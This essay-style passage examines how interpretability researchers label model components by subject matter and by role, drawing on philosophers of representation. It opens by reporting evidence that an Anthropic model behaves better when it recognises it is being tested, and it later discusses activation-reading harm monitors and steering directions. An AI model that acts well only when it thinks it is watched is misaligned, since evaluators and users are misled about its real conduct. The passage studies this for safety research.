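Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, shows why auditors need both answers. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic used pairs of prompts to build three directions in Mythos Preview for concepts such as being tested and being monitored, then suppressed them during the model's usual behavioral tests. The model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. These results give at least a rough idea of how much to discount the model's good behavior.

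Anthropic reported that internal readings linked evaluation awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. A judge model assigned the scores after reading an investigator's findings, so the link to a choice is an interpretation of the readings. Suppressing the awareness and rerunning the tests, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, would show more directly whether the model behaves worse without it.

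## Can subject matter be separated from role at all?

Describing a component's subject matter and its role separately makes sense only if they are different things. Many philosophers who study representation (the relation between a state and what it is about) would object that they can't be fully separated. The objection runs as follows:

1. To give a component a subject-matter label is to say that it is about something, such as harmful requests.
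2. A component's activity correlates with many things at once, and correlation doesn't settle which of them it is about.
3. What does settle this is how the rest of the system uses the component.
4. A subject-matter label is therefore incomplete without a description of the component's role.

A researcher could avoid the conclusion by using "harmful requests" as shorthand for "active on harmful requests". But researchers usually want to say more, such as that a model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one, and a mere correlation can't be wrong about a request.

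### Information

Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings about a tree's age, because one reliably varies with the other. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains that the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished this natural information from representation, which also requires a state to play a content-bearing role in a system's processing. A system can therefore carry much information about something without representing it.

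*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. Suppose a component labelled "harmful requests" activates on "How to kill a Python process". If its function is to represent harm, the activation is an error. If it only carries information, the activation correctly indicates something else, such as alarming words, and the label is wrong.

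Ruth Millikan argued in a 1989 paper against the view that a state is about whatever it tracks under normal conditions, and that errors occur when conditions are abnormal. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the problem is that many different conditions are statistically normal. A red face can be a sign of sunburn, exertion or overheating, and none of these is unusual. Probes have the same problem, because a researcher who chooses a training set is in effect choosing the normal conditions, and several properties may vary together within that set.

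### Consumers and conceptual roles

Millikan's own theory starts from whatever uses the signal. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains it with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey, the producer, gives the call, and the others, the consumers, respond. The call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. If they run up trees, which protects them from leopards but not from eagles, the call is about leopards, even if most calls are false alarms.

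In a language model, the consumers are later layers, and training takes the place of natural selection. On Millikan's theory, the business-and-war feature would be about situations where promoting "war" improves the model's predictions, roughly rivalries that English speakers call wars. This is close to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined label.

Ned Block defends a broader version of the idea. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), he describes the view that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making, including the effects it would have in situations that never arise. He points out in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) that the same ink marks might be a picture in one community and a word in another. Similarly, a vector that represents Texas in one model would probably mean nothing in one with different weights.

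But Block also thinks that internal role doesn't determine all of a thought's meaning. Two teenagers on duplicate planets could both think "Michael Jackson struts" and be identical in everything inside their heads, yet be thinking about different people. Block calls what they share "narrow meaning" and the part that depends on the outside world "wide meaning". The Dallas experiment established only the internal role of the "Texas" features. Whether they refer to the actual Texas also depends on how the model's training text is connected to the world.

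### Functions that don't depend on content

Circuit researchers mostly use an idea of function that involves no theory of meaning. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Cummins argues that a part's function helps explain what the whole system does, not why the part exists. A heart circulates blood and makes sounds, but only the circulation helps explain how the body gets nutrients. Researchers studying the name circuit similarly start with something the model can do, then work out what each attention head contributes to it.

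A part can have a function in this sense without being necessary. Cummins gives the example of the left kidney, which removes waste from the blood even though the right one would normally be enough. Similarly, when researchers knock out GPT-2's name mover heads, other heads make up for the loss.

Millikan contrasts these "Cummins functions" with "proper functions", which depend on history. A part's proper function is, roughly, what earlier parts of its kind did that explains why such parts still exist. Fertilising an egg is the proper function of sperm, although very few sperm do it. The difference matters when researchers say that a component malfunctions. Li and colleagues suggested that some attention heads might malfunction on unfamiliar strings of parentheses, which is easy to understand if training shaped those heads to do something else, but harder to explain if a head's function is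 just what it currently contributes.

Cummins didn't think correlation could explain content either. *Interpretational Semantics* argues that representation is supposed to explain how a system keeps track of the world, so it can't just be keeping track. For example, knowing that one of a model's components is active when harmful requests occur explains little about how the model recognises them.

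### Harding's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
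- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition. They are relative to a task that the researcher specifies.

The test for Information is a probe that succeeds on new inputs. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

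Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty about it that remains after seeing the activation. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry a lot of information about the property.

To test Use, the researcher changes the activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties barely change their answers. The model's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes information about whether the subject is singular, and the model becomes equally likely to write either word, this is evidence that it was using that information. If it switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the answer may be worse, but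 the model still treats the subject as singular. Amnesic probing approximates this test.

The test for Misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes read "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then judges the sentence more likely to be grammatical, this supports the explanation that it had mistaken the noun for a verb.

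*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps similar conditions for information and use but drops the one for misrepresentation, on the grounds that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success on a particular task. A model that overestimates every price by 10% can still put the prices in the right order. This is a good reason not to expect every error to harm performance, but explaining what makes the estimates errors still requires some account of what the component is supposed to represent.

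### A harm signal that the model ignores

Suppose a probe uses one direction in a chat model to correctly classify 98% of new requests as harmful or harmless. The direction meets the Information condition. A researcher then removes the information, so that no plausible probe for harmfulness does better than guessing, while probes for other properties are unaffected. If the model still refuses and answers exactly the same requests, the direction fails the Use condition for the task of deciding what to refuse.

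This direction also fails the Misrepresentation condition. Suppose the model has answered a harmful request that the probe classified as harmless. Correcting the activation along this direction doesn't change the answer, because nothing that affects the answer depends on it. So the error is the probe's, and the model didn't misrepresent the request through this direction.

By Harding's standards, the direction carries information about harmfulness but does not represent harmfulness in this task. The model might still use the direction for something else, such as choosing a serious tone.

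Suppose a developer builds a monitor that reads the direction and blocks any request it marks as harmful. The direction then has a consumer outside the model. Cummins describes a similar case. A stone falls onto a mosaic when a building collapses, and local people use its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Cummins accepts that the stone has this function, although the function doesn't explain how the stone got there. The direction can likewise represent harmfulness for the combined system of model and monitor. The objection is therefore compatible with using such monitors, but it counts against inferring from a monitor's success that the model itself treats the requests as harmful.

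### Do role labels depend on subject matter?

Role may also depend on subject matter. Most role labels mention a subject. For example, "copies the earlier name" mentions names, and "say a capital" mentions capitals. Even "refusal", which one of the researchers called mainly a functional name, identifies replies by what they mean.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* defines use in terms of content. A system uses a state only if its operations are sensitive to what the state is about, and not merely to the state's position in a distributional or syntactic space. If content also depends on use, neither can be defined without the other.

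In practice, researchers can often describe a component's role without referring to subject matter. A researcher must recognise names to label a head "copies the earlier name", but the head may treat a name like any other token. The label "negative name mover" turned out not to need the word "name", because that head suppresses copying in general. An entropy neuron lowers the model's confidence whatever the text is about. When a role label does need a subject, researchers can start with a rough guess about the subject, test what the component does, and revise both descriptions.

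The converse objection therefore holds for many role labels, but not all. It also conflates two ways of mentioning a subject. A label can use the subject to describe a component's inputs and outputs without requiring a theory of content. It requires one only if it claims that the component represents that subject.

### Two levels or two questions?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explaining an information-processing system. The computational level describes which outputs the system produces from which inputs, and why. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to produce them. The implementational level describes how the physical parts, or the vectors and weights in a language model, carry out those steps.

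Subject matter and role can be described at the same level of explanation. Harding places explanations that involve representations at the algorithmic level, and an algorithm needs both states that stand for something and steps that operate on them. In the algorithm that Huang and colleagues matched to a model's activations, one state stands for the position of the unrepeated name, and a later step outputs the name at that position. The first is a description by subject matter and the second a description by role.

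Descriptions by subject matter and by role constrain each other. Someone who writes numbers in decimal digits can add them column by column, but the same steps don't work for Roman numerals. What a state represents, and in what form, limits what later steps can do with it. Subject matter and role are therefore better understood as answers to two questions at the same level of description.

Some labels belong to different levels. "Adds a large vector that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero" describes how an entropy neuron is implemented, while "lowers confidence" describes what this achieves. Both labels can be complete and correct. "Business competition" and "war" belong to the same level, and each describes one part of a step but omits the other. A label based only on correlation may not belong to any level, because if no later part of the model uses the component, its subject matter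 doesn't help explain how the model works.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, approach the problem through evidence rather than meaning. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals, and apply it to refusal:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
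|---|---|---|
| Activations correlate with refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Changing the activations changes refusal | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks |
| For one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

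The boundary between intervention and counterfactual is less clear for a language model than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't go back and withhold a drug. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed. They leave open when activation patching gives the same answer as a counterfactual.

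Their point about steering matters for role labels. Suppose that adding a direction reliably makes a model more honest. The direction is then a "control handle", a place where someone can intervene to change honesty, but it need not be a variable that the model itself uses. It may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take, and many other directions may have the same effect. To show that the model uses the direction, researchers would need evidence that it works on new kinds of text, that its effects are specific, and ideally that it combines with the model's other computations as a proposed algorithm predicts.

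"Makes the model more honest when added" and "controls the model's honesty" are different role labels. The first describes what an experimenter can do with a direction, and the second describes what the direction does when nobody intervenes. The first may be all a developer needs for steering, but it is weaker evidence that the direction will work in a monitor, which has to read the direction while the model runs normally.

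Joshi and colleagues also argue that a subject-matter label depends on the texts a researcher compares. If the honest examples are also more formal, "honesty" and "formality" fit the data equally well. They propose recording the comparison along with the label, so readers know which alternatives it excluded.

A pilot study used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. In 53.5% of the claims Claude could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. Excusing certain conventional phrases lowered the figure to 47%. Both role verbs such as "performs" and subject-matter verbs such as "represents" caused this problem.

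The exact percentages depend on a disputed theory of content. The study's scale places "encodes" and "represents" at the counterfactual level, so using either word to describe a probing result counts as a large overstatement. But someone who uses "encodes" to mean only "carries information about" hasn't overstated anything, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use the word this way. They also say that deleting part-of-speech information barely affected BERT, but neither amnesic probing nor the later corrections to it found this.

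### A reply to the objection

One reply is to stop asking what components are really about. Nanda and colleagues defend a pragmatic view, on which a label is good if it helps with a well-chosen task. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test task matters only if it will carry over to the real one, which requires ruling out other explanations of the success. But a pragmatist can try to rule them out with harder tests. Joshi and colleagues accept that such tests partly address the problem, and they have not yet shown that their own framework can predict failures.

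A better reply accepts that a component is about something only if the system uses it, but denies that this makes subject matter and role the same. Shea holds that many explanations in cognitive science rely on internal states that have a useful relation to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes. The relation and the interaction both have to serve a task or function, but either can be present without the other. The ignored harm signal is related to harm even though the system doesn't use it, and an entropy neuron affects the output but has no obvious subject.

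Harding's conditions make this reply practical, because a researcher can test Information with a probe and Use with an intervention, and the two results can differ. The objection is right that "about" claims both Information and Use. But evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other, and a label supported by only one may still be useful.

The reply assumes that researchers can change the information about one property without changing the rest. Harding admits that this may be impossible when two properties are closely correlated, and that in some of these cases there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. The "desperate" vector in Claude could be an example. If no intervention could separate desperation from having run out of options, there might be no fact about which of the two the vector represents, even if researchers could predict all of its effects.
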